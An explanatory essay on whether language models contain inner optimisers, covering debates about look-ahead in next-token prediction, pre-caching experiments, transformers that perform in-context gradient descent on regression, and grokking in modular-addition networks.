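Even when the text is fixed, the right prediction for one token can depend on the tokens after it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who took part in the debate, gave the example of choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. Suppose a story has reached "At breakfast she ate" and only six continuations are possible.

| Continuation | Probability |
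|---|---|
| a banana | 0.30 |
| an apple | 0.20 |
| an orange | 0.16 |
| a pear | 0.13 |
| a boiled egg | 0.12 |
| an egg | 0.09 |

The probability of "an" is the sum over the continuations that need it:

P("an") = 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.45

A network could compute this by looking ahead, estimating the probability of each phrase and adding up the probabilities of those that begin with a vowel sound. It could also store the answer. If the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin this way and 450 of them continue with "an", an association between the opening words and 0.45 gives the same prediction without representing any food. One forum user tested GPT-3 on a similar choice and concluded that it probably looks ahead, but either method could produce correct articles.

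A change of context can distinguish the look-ahead method from the stored association. If the story has mentioned that the only food in the house was a bowl of apples, "an" should have a probability close to 1. The look-ahead method reaches that probability by ruling out the other phrases, while the stored association still gives 0.45 unless training covered that case. The circuits that researchers have since found for "a" and "an" in language models are better evidence than the articles a model predicts.

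The look-ahead method adds up all the options in proportion to their probability rather than searching for the best one, and the most likely option, "a banana", doesn't decide the answer. A network that worked this way would look ahead without being a mesa-optimiser.

### What an imperfect predictor could gain

The forum user capybaralet objected that beam search would not help an optimal predictor. By conservation of expected evidence, a forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts one would make after seeing each possible piece of further evidence, weighted by its probability. The figure of 0.45 already sums over every way the sentence might continue, so examining those continuations cannot improve it.

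Beam search would make it worse. A beam width of two keeps only "a banana" and "an apple", and weighting them by their scores gives "an" a probability of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. A width of three also keeps "an orange", which raises the probability to 0.36 / 0.66 ≈ 0.55.

Maxwell replied that nothing can improve a perfect predictor, but that real predictors are imperfect during and after training. This is true, but looking ahead does not help every imperfect predictor. Suppose a network gives "an" a probability of 0.30. If it samples continuations from its own probabilities, 30% of them will start with "an", so the estimate stays at 0.30. Looking ahead helps only if the network has learned something about the later words that its estimate for the article doesn't reflect. For example, it might have learned how often people eat each food at breakfast without connecting this to articles, and going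 through the foods would then correct the estimate from 0.30 to 0.45.

Another participant, nostalgebraist, saw no reason for a network's computation to divide into a good predictor that ignores later words and a look-ahead procedure on top. The procedure would take many parameters and gain little. This seems right for common phrases, since gradient descent can correct the article directly. The case for look-ahead is stronger when the combination of words is new but its parts are familiar. Capybaralet also accepted that a network might approximate beam search as an efficient way to estimate the right probabilities.

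Maxwell had suggested building the amplified model and checking whether it gave real text a higher probability. Du, Mei and Eisner built a similar model in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023). For every prediction, a small transformer sampled five continuations of five tokens each, and one or two added layers took all of them as input before predicting the next token. They tested the model on predicting the variables of logical formulas, filling in missing letters in English words and inflecting words in 52 languages. One look-ahead layer typically helped about as much as two ordinary layers.

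However, when the researchers made the sampled continuations almost random, performance fell only slightly on the formulas and the missing letters, perhaps because those models were using the extra positions as space for computation. On inflection, performance fell quickly, so the content of the continuations mattered there. That supports Maxwell's claim that looking ahead can improve an imperfect predictor, but on only one of the three tasks. The researchers also built the look-ahead in by hand, which leaves open whether gradient descent would find it.

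### How far ahead text is predictable

Nostalgebraist's main objection was that predicting text is like forecasting the weather, where even the best possible forecast quickly gets worse with distance. People write to tell readers things the earlier text doesn't let them work out, and a language model can't determine for certain who wrote the text or for whom. A predictor that was very good over a short distance would therefore do little better than guessing at a few times that distance. "Orange" wasn't necessarily a bad guess either, since the author might have been writing about words that are hard to rhyme.

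By a rough calculation, a model with an average loss of 3.28 per token, typical of a small one, gives five real tokens in a row a combined probability of about e^(−16.4), or one in 13 million. A beam of a few continuations will therefore almost never contain the real one. But the choice of "an" depends only on the first sound of the next word, which is much easier to predict than the whole continuation. Maxwell similarly argued that look-ahead need not be accurate as long as it improves the probabilities for the next word.

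He also suggested that a network that had learned to look a short way ahead might need only a small change to look further. He suspected this could be true of recurrent networks but not of GPT-3's architecture, and nostalgebraist agreed about transformers. The objection about separate copies of a loop also supports this view of transformers, because each further round of look-ahead would need its own layers.

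Byrnes took a position between them. He thought GPT-3 looked ahead very often, perhaps always, but through "concepts that extend over many tokens" instead of beam search. The network might represent the sentence's cadence, the idea it conveys or an idiom it has begun, and choose a word that fits. Such a concept can be right even when every exact forecast of the coming words is wrong, so nostalgebraist's objection is weaker against this kind of lookahead.

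Maxwell classed these concepts as learned heuristics, which worried him less because they would be harder to reuse for planning elsewhere. Byrnes then asked about a model that evaluates in parallel whether a sentence will turn into a question, or whether a story will end happily, and picks the next word based on the likelier outcome. Maxwell answered that mesa-optimisation is a matter of degree, and that the important question is whether the machinery for weighing possibilities would also work in other domains. Byrnes doubted that it had to transfer, because text covers almost every domain and training could teach a network to weigh possibilities in each one.

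### How loss at later tokens shapes earlier activations

Training on fixed text rewards a network for preparing for later predictions, but not for steering the text. Attention at each position uses numbers called keys and values, which the network computes from the activations at earlier positions. The activations at one position therefore affect the predictions there and at all later positions.

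Gradient descent follows both paths. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j, and ∇_i counts only the effect of the weights through their use at position i, then the gradient of the total loss is

Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∇_i ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i change the activations at position i in ways that help later predictions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a single set of activations has to serve both purposes.

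In "At breakfast she ate", a list of likely foods does not help the network predict "she" after "breakfast", but it does help two tokens later, when the network has to choose an article. The terms with j > i can therefore train the network to start working out the foods at "breakfast".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term pre-caching for this kind of preparation, in which the network computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. Their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, is that what the network computes for the current prediction also happens to help later. For example, a network may already need to represent that the scene is a meal to predict "she" and "ate", and this also helps it predict the article.

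The paper measures how much pre-caching contributes by training models "myopically", with the terms for j > i removed from the gradient. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to help later positions. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training.

The first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x. With probability p, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions, and otherwise it is the current x. A two-layer transformer does best if it computes and stores sin(10x) at every position, then adds up the stored values later. Ordinary models appeared to do this. Probes found the current sine after the first layer and the previous ten sines after the second.

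The preparation appeared even when it was rarely useful. When p is 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten outputs will need a given sine. The ordinary model still had a scaled error of 0.096, while the myopic model had 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. The researchers trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

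| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved about 94% of that reduction. The third row shows how much the ordinary model's immediate predictions suffer because it also prepares for later ones. A model that focused on immediate prediction, with the preparation already done for it, had a loss only 0.02 lower. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the result for a model of this size.

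In a second experiment, on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. Wu and colleagues started from checkpoints that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so the gap partly reflects how well each model adapted to myopic training. The growth is still some evidence that larger models prepare more for later tokens.

Neither result settles Maxwell's question. The model that stores sines does arithmetic in advance but doesn't compare candidates. A myopic model could still search within a single prediction. Going through the possible foods at "ate" improves the prediction of the next token, so myopic training rewards it as much as ordinary training does.

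### Later results on features that do not help at once

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it is not. They traced how training built up the representation of each square in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The loss on the next move did not detectably help the model learn to represent squares that had no effect on the next legal moves. The model still learned them, though less reliably, through pre-caching and circuit sharing.

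Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a much larger gap than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. The gaps are hard to compare because the experiments used different text and cut the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that as well. Rofin and colleagues' myopic models had more trouble learning to use earlier text, which may explain part of the larger gap. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax did not depend on pre-caching.

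Retraining was too expensive for a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, so the researchers removed one feature at a time and compared its effects on the next prediction and on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between these effects often concerned code or other formal text. The researchers then trained a linear map to read tokens up to five places further ahead from the model's activations. The map relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions than on those that mainly affected the next one. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

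It is good evidence that pre-caching is not the main reason later tokens are readable from the activations, but it is weaker evidence against planning. If a network represents "apple" at "ate" and uses it to choose "an", removing that feature changes the very next token. The feature could then count as serving the immediate prediction by this measure, even though the network is looking ahead.

### Text written by planners

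So far, predicting the text has not required much planning. But the 2019 conditions for mesa-optimisation included human behaviour in the data, and one participant in the 2020 debate noted that human-written text could push a model to plan even though the training method doesn't.

Du and colleagues develop this argument. When an agent acts to reach a goal, the simplest description of its behaviour may include the goal. To predict the agent, a model has to either plan as the agent did or store the results of planning. Planning takes time on every prediction, and storing the results takes space and training data.

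Du and colleagues' logical formulas show how much harder it can be to predict the next variable's value than to score a complete setting of the variables. Each formula has 15 variables and 64 clauses, and a setting is more probable the fewer clauses it violates. Scoring a complete setting is easy, but after the first five variables, the exact probability of the sixth depends on all 1,024 ways to complete the setting. With 60 variables there would be 2⁵⁵ ways, about 36 million billion. Earlier theoretical work found that, under standard assumptions, a predictor for some distributions of this kind needs time or storage that grows faster than any polynomial. Du and colleagues accept that these distributions are artificial, and they expect people who speak in real time to look ahead only a little.

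A predictor needs to store little to handle rhymes, because a rule that few lines end in "orange" covers most poems. But no stored line of play exactly fits a chess problem with a new position. The solution may be forced for several moves, and a predictor that can find it can forecast much further ahead than in ordinary prose, so the weather analogy fails for text like this. The clearest case, suggested by the same participant, is a model trained to predict the moves of a program that searches. Later work on chess networks has trained such models. Even where predicting the data requires look-ahead, gradient descent may not find it, and next-token training has failed in this way on some simple graph problems.

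## Transformers that solve a regression problem while reading it

Small transformers trained to predict the next token have learned to fit a model to the numbers they have read so far and use it to predict the next ones. This is optimisation without choosing moves or routes. It is also a form of in-context learning, in which predictions improve as examples accumulate in the input while the network's weights stay fixed. It is the clearest case of optimisation inside a trained predictor, because researchers worked out beforehand what weights such an algorithm would need and could compare them with the trained weights.

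### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose a predictor reads the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and has to predict y when x is 3. It assumes that y = wx and needs a value for w. Least squares scores each w by half the average squared error over the N points:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (y_i − w x_i)²

The gradient of this is −(1/N) Σ (y_i − w x_i) x_i. At w = 0 it equals −(1/N) Σ y_i x_i, so one gradient step of size η leads to

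w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i

With η = 0.4, the weight is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention layer can produce the same number. The current position computes a query, and each position that it can read supplies a key and a value. An ordinary layer multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and uses these to average the values. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so its output for a query q is Σ v_i (k_i q). If each key is x_i and each value is η y_i / N, the output is

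Σ (η y_i / N)(x_i q) = [(η/N) Σ y_i x_i] q = wq

For the two points, the values are 0.4 and 0.8, and the products of key and query are 3 and 6. The layer's output is 0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, which is what a model with weight 2 would predict, although the layer may never compute that weight.

A step size of 0.4 is ideal for these points because their average squared input is 2.5, and 1 divided by 2.5 is 0.4. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent needs several steps. Each layer could take one step if it also subtracted its fit from the y-values, leaving the remaining errors for the next layer.

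| Steps taken | Weight | Prediction for x = 3 | Errors left on the two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 and 0.5 |

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proves that one linear-attention layer can take such a gradient descent step for every position in a sequence at once. Stacking these layers in a next-token predictor does not quite give ordinary gradient descent, because a position cannot attend to later ones. The network therefore corrects early examples using less data than late ones.

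A fixed step size also works only for inputs of a certain size. For the points (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, a step of 0.4 gives a weight of 8 and a prediction of 24. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore describe a second construction, in which most layers rescale the inputs according to the data and a final layer takes one gradient step. With one input variable, this rescaling, called preconditioning, amounts to dividing by the average squared input. That average is 10 for the new points, which brings the weight back to 2.

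### What training produced

To test whether training produces anything like this, von Oswald and colleagues generated sequences from a linear rule. Each observation was a vector (a list of numbers), and the next one was W times the current one plus some noise, where W was a random matrix that changes a vector's direction but not its length. Every sequence had a new W, so memorising one rule could not give good predictions. They trained the models on ordinary next-token prediction with squared error.

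Least squares needs pairs of observations, an earlier one as the input and the next one as the target, but each token contained only one observation. The first attention layer of the trained transformers solved this by copying the previous observation into the current position. After that layer, a probe could read the previous observation almost perfectly, but not earlier ones. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, so that one observation no longer determined the next, the probe could read about four earlier observations. This matches the theory, in which a linear predictor then needs several past observations as input.

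The evidence about the later layers is strongest for the simplest network, a single layer of linear attention that received its observations already paired. Its trained weights had the pattern the construction requires. One gradient step reproduced its outputs perfectly once the researchers also fitted the step size and starting weights.

The match is less direct for deeper networks. The researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head of a linear network with 16 and lose almost no accuracy, but they found it difficult to interpret the resulting formula as their construction. They then used probes, which decoded both the next observation and the preconditioned input more accurately from each successive layer. Many methods would make the next observation easier to decode in later layers, so the preconditioned input is a more specific sign of the construction, although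 a probe can't show that the network uses it.

Full transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, also behaved much like the algorithm. As the sequence grew longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the preconditioned method, respectively. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned that method to predict well, not to imitate the networks.

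The experiments also gave evidence against a rival explanation, that the network finds the most similar earlier observation and copies what came after it. Such copying depends on softmax to pick out one match, but replacing the softmax attention in any layer after the first with linear attention trained to imitate it hardly changed the loss, provided the observations contained enough numbers. Copying from similar cases also gets worse as observations become longer, while least squares hardly does.

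A forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, criticises an earlier paper from the same group, which had trained transformers directly on regression problems. That paper compared how each network's output changed with its input to how gradient descent's output did. The two agreed exactly for one linear layer. Deeper linear networks matched only a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs, and softmax networks did not match exactly. According to the post, the researchers may have tried algorithms until one fitted. Preconditioning gives a mathematical reason to transform the inputs, which makes this less likely, but the post is right that similar losses and predictions don't prove that two systems run the same algorithm.

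The post also plays down the exact result on the grounds that a one-layer linear transformer amounts to one matrix multiplication. This argument is less convincing, because even "linear" attention is not a linear function of its inputs. The prediction of 6 came from multiplying together the y-values, x-values and query, all of which are inputs.

### Reusing the algorithm on new tasks

Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the trained networks a task they had never seen. Each training sequence had followed one rule, but the new sequences alternated between unrelated inputs and their labels (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). Without further training, the networks made better predictions as they read more pairs. When a second regression task followed the first in the same sequence, they learned that one as well.

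Pairing every neighbour caused a characteristic error. Given 1, 2, 2, 4, meaning the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the network also pairs the first label with the second input, which adds the false pair (2, 2). Least squares on all three pairs gives a weight of 14/9 ≈ 1.56 and predicts about 4.7 for an input of 3, instead of 6. Researchers had already noticed that large language models sometimes get worse after the first few examples before they improve, and the false pairs produced the same pattern here. Adding a separator token after each pair, and training only that token, made the predictions considerably better.

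This error is good evidence about the mechanism. Plain least squares on all neighbouring pairs had a similar error curve, and we would not expect a network that had learned regression in some more general way to include the false pairs.

### When training reaches the gradient step

Training may never find a set of weights that performs gradient descent, even if one exists. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that training does find one in a simplified case. The network is a single layer of linear attention that receives paired observations. Each sequence follows x_(t+1) = W x_t without noise, and W multiplies each coordinate by its own complex number of magnitude 1, so the coordinate's magnitude stays constant.

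The result depends on the distribution of the first observation. If its coordinates are drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero and finite higher moments, such as a normal distribution, training converges to weights that implement one gradient step from zero on the least-squares problem. The proof assumes that the initial weights have a suitable diagonal pattern. In simulations that started from random weights, the trained weights also had a diagonal structure, but the step size could differ between coordinates.

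Finding the gradient step doesn't guarantee good predictions. On long sequences, the network's prediction for a coordinate is the correct value multiplied by cx², where c is the learned step size and x is the coordinate's size. It is correct only if cx² = 1, and no single c can achieve this for coordinates of different sizes. The squared error is x²(1 − cx²)², whose average is lowest at

c = E[x⁴] / E[x⁶]

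where E stands for the average. For a normal distribution with variance σ², this is 3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²). The average of cx² is then σ² / (5σ²), or one fifth. The network's predictions are therefore far too small on average, however much of the sequence it reads. Large coordinates cause this, because they dominate the squared error and push training towards a small step.

The layer predicts correctly only if the data meet a stronger condition, under which the same rescaling works for every sequence. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a first observation with a single non-zero coordinate, equal to either +s or −s for some fixed s, so that a step size of 1/s² is always right. They note that common distributions, such as the normal, fail the stronger condition, and suggest that deeper or more complex networks could overcome the problem.

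Zheng and colleagues also examined what happens when the first observation is always a list of ones, which violates the first condition. Training then does not end at a plain gradient step. In simulations, the off-diagonal weights, which should have been zero, became nonzero, and the network appeared to run a preconditioned version of gradient descent instead. Training reached the plain step only when the researchers kept those weights from changing. They conclude that training will not generally produce plain gradient descent, although they prove this only for the list of ones.

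So the algorithm a network learns depends on quite fine details of the data, even in a one-layer network. That makes it risky to assume that a language model trained on text has learned the same one.

### Whether language models do the same

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that attention can be rewritten in the form of a gradient update, and that a language model given examples in its prompt therefore trains itself implicitly. They also reported that examples in the prompt changed a model's behaviour in much the same way as fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on those examples.

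The algebra alone cannot establish this. As *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects, if every linear-attention layer can be called a gradient update, we learn nothing about what a layer has learned by calling it one. The comparison with fine-tuning would have been better evidence, but it had problems too.

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 1.3-billion-parameter models and added untrained ones. One measure compared the direction in which prompt examples shifted each attention layer's output with the direction in which fine-tuning shifted it. On film reviews, the trained model scored 0.05 and the untrained one 0.09, where 1 would mean identical directions. The untrained model scored at least as high on four of five datasets, even though it could not learn from examples.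 A corrected measure based on attention scores gave the original claim more support, with the trained model scoring higher on three of the five datasets.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that when examples in a prompt change what a layer does, the change can depend only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on later ones. A version of fine-tuning that updated each layer without using later ones resembled in-context learning more closely, with the average score on the first measure rising from 0.10 to 0.17, though both scores are low. This objection applies to the idea that a language model imitates the training of its own weights, but not to the small transformers, which fit a separate linear model in their activations.

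Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested both ideas on LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They separate the claim that some transformer weights implement gradient descent from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because the training data consisted of the same kind of problem the algorithm solves.

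Their most direct evidence comes from giving LLaMA up to eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The model's most likely next tokens differed between the two methods, and learning from the prompt usually worked better. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% accuracy, and on 512 reached 69%. This suggests that the examples in a prompt often help the model recognise a task it has already learned. In a prompt that pairs countries with their capitals, for instance, the model doesn't have to learn that Berlin is the capital of Germany, only that the task is to name capitals.

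Two other arguments from Shen and colleagues are weaker. The first is that the construction's key and query matrices would be almost all zeros at LLaMA's size, whereas LLaMA's own matrices are not. But the same computation in rotated coordinates would have few zeros. The second is that gradient descent on a batch of examples ignores their order, while LLaMA's answers depend on it. But an internal least-squares fit could also depend on order if it used the flawed pairing found in the small transformers. Reversing the two points changes the input to 2, 4, 1, 2 and the neighbouring pairs to (2, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 2), which lowers the fitted weight from 1.56 to 0.67. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out an exact batch update on correctly separated examples, but not every gradient-based method.

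Shen and colleagues could not search LLaMA for every smaller model it might contain, so they fine-tuned a few likely sets of weights. They call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "an open hypothesis". *From Words to Numbers* (2024) also describes the question as debated, and *Context Collapse* (2026) presents gradient descent as one theoretical account of in-context learning among others, such as averaging over the hypotheses that fit the context. The evidence so far is strongly against prompting being equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, but it leaves open whether some circuits in language models fit small models to their input.

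### Layers with the optimiser built in

If transformers often solve least-squares problems internally, a layer designed to solve them should help. Von Oswald and colleagues tested their hypothesis further with such a layer, which they call a mesa-layer. It treats the keys as inputs and the values as targets, finds the linear model that best fits all the pairs so far, with a small penalty on large weights, and applies that model to the query. On the synthetic sequences, one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed ordinary transformers with seven attention layers.

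The first version had to process a sequence one position at a time, which made training slow. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced the solver with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative procedure that can work on many positions in parallel. The new layer can also give older tokens less weight. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text and compared them with transformers of the same size that differed only in how they combined information across positions.

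MesaNet predicted text about as well as the transformer on average, doing better early in a sequence and worse later. With 100 examples of a word-unscrambling task in the prompt, it scored 10.1% against the transformer's 7.0%, but on tasks that required recalling facts from the prompt, it scored 41.8% against 52.3%. Its solver normally ran for 30 steps. When the solver could stop once its answer was accurate enough, it averaged about nine steps and the model performed just as well. Even so, each prediction took considerably more computation than in similar recurrent models.

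These results show that fitting linear models to the context is useful for predicting text. They are only weak evidence that ordinary transformers do it, because a designed layer can be useful even if training would not have produced it. The gap in recall also suggests that softmax attention does something for which least squares is a poor substitute. In an earlier workshop version of the mesa-optimisation paper, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesised that transformers perform well because their architecture is biased towards mesa-optimisation. The later version limits its explanation to the settings it studied.

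MesaNet also differs from the 2019 picture of a mesa-optimiser in that programmers, not gradient descent, produced its optimiser, the solver. Gradient descent did find the inner objectives, because training determined the keys, values and queries, and therefore which problems the solver works on.

### How much of a mesa-optimiser this is

The small transformers meet part of the 2019 definition. They have an inner objective, the squared error on the observations so far, and their layers reduce it step by step. They don't compare several candidate models and pick the best, but neither does the gradient descent used to train networks, and Hubinger and colleagues count that as an optimiser. Sourbut uses "search" more narrowly, excluding fitting a line by inverting a matrix. That would rule out the mesa-layer and any network that approximates the same calculation.

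It is also debatable whether the objective is "explicitly represented". No part of the one-layer network computes a squared error and uses it as a score. The weights contain only the update that follows from squared error, so although the network adapts readily to new data, nobody could switch it to a different criterion by changing one setting. With absolute error, for example, the first gradient step would use only the sign of each y-value, which a linear-attention layer with the same keys and values cannot compute.

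The network in these experiments does nothing that resembles planning. It doesn't represent later observations to choose the present one, and it doesn't compare courses of action. Its inner objective is to fit numbers already in its input, not to bring about any state of the world. The experiments also don't show the optimiser displacing other solutions, because every sequence had a new rule and so there were no useful stored rules to replace.

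Transformers trained on regression problems show that gradient descent can build an iterative optimiser in a network whose layers do not share weights. Regression makes this unusually easy. A network that performs just one gradient step already predicts better, and each further layer can improve its predictions a little more, so training favours each added step. A partly learned route search may not improve predictions.

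## General solutions that displace memorised ones: modular addition and mixtures of tasks

In small transformers, researchers have seen general solutions replace memorised answers during training, and they have also seen the reverse. These networks do arithmetic, fit lines or label images, and none of them searches over plans. The experiments are still the most direct evidence on displacement, because they show when one learned solution replaces another and what drives the change.

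### Generalisation long after memorisation

Modular arithmetic works like a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 = 37. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of operations like this. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 8 comes after 7.

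In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network answered that half almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly changed until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after about a million steps. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

The delay was longer with less training data. When the network trained on 25–30% of a table for combining permutations, removing 1% of the training data increased the time it took to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out parts of the table rose more or less together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the steps allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

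### The circuit for addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Using weight decay, they trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 (30%) of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon got every training sum right, but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) to get nearly all the others right.

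The final network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers combine the sines and cosines of the two angles, θ for a and φ for b, using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

The last step gives every possible answer c a score that is approximately

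Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where α_k is the weight on frequency k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency can leave the runner-up very close. With k = 1, for instance, the number after the correct one scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the number after it about −1.97.

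These cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's raw scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. These tests give much stronger evidence than a probe could, because they show that the output depends on the circuit and very little else.

Other networks solve the task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. It also notes that different training settings produced different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies two-layer networks learn to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some features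 over others.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they used two measures to look for it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five frequencies kept in its output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums with those frequencies removed, so it is low while memorised answers are still enough to get the sums right.

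| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Drops sharply |

The network answers the training sums correctly at both epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, but using different methods. By the end, it can no longer answer them well without the circuit, so the circuit has fully displaced the memorised solution. Most of this displacement happens before it shows in performance on unseen sums. That performance improves suddenly late in training, when the network loses what remains of its memorised answers.

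Both measures rest on the assumption that memorised answers are spread over all frequencies and so survive the removal of five of them. Researchers also need to know the final circuit to compute either measure, which makes the method hard to use on a network that nobody has reverse-engineered.

In the comments on Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), an earlier account of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training in the middle phase would strengthen a circuit that is still too weak to perform the task. The extra weights incur a penalty, and the network still needs its memorised answers. Nanda replied that the network probably weakens the memorised answers at the same time, as the smooth rise in excluded loss suggests, but that he had not examined this enough to be confident.

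### Why the general circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation that also helps with Kokotajlo's puzzle. The networks minimise

cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is correct, cross-entropy still falls if the correct answer's score rises further above the others, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

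The network adds the scores from its general and memorising circuits. If a weak general circuit supplies a tenth of the total score, the memorising circuit has to supply only the other nine tenths, so the network can reduce its weights before the general circuit can work alone.

According to Varma and colleagues, grokking occurs only if a model has both a general circuit and a memorising one, and the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. They built a small simulation with two lookup tables, one of which also gave the right answers on unseen inputs. The simulation never generalised when they made that table less efficient, and it generalised without delay when they made both tables equally quick to learn.

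Which solution is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. Every new example adds something to memorise, but a general circuit already gives the right answer for it. Suppose that, to reach a certain score, memorising takes 2 units of squared weight per example, while the general circuit takes 600 units in total, however many examples there are.

| Training examples (D) | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general circuit | General circuit's share of the score at the lowest total cost |
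|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 600 | 25% |
| 300 | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 77% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 91% |

The critical dataset size is 300, where the costs are equal. The last column assumes that a circuit has to double its weights to double its score, which multiplies its squared weights by four. If the general circuit supplies a share s of the score, the total cost is

600s² + 2D(1 − s)²

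which is lowest at s = 2D / (2D + 600). Memorisation therefore shrinks as the data grow but never disappears. The result changes if each circuit runs through two layers whose weights multiply together. Doubling the score then only doubles the squared weights, the total cost becomes 600s + 2D(1 − s), and the cheaper circuit should supply everything. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes can occur in their model, so greater efficiency doesn't guarantee complete displacement.

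Stronger weight decay multiplies both costs by the same factor, so it should not move the critical size.

### Tests of the efficiency account

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on addition modulo 113. They studied memorisation alone by training networks on random answers, which have no pattern to learn. For the general circuit alone, they used networks trained on so much data that over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. As the training set grew, memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, while general ones did not. The weight size needed also varied a lot with the random starting weights.

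Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network could lose its general solution, an effect they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the sums until the networks had learned the circuit, then continued training on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the omitted sums fell to nearly zero, even though no new examples contradicted them. The drop was sharp and came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay.

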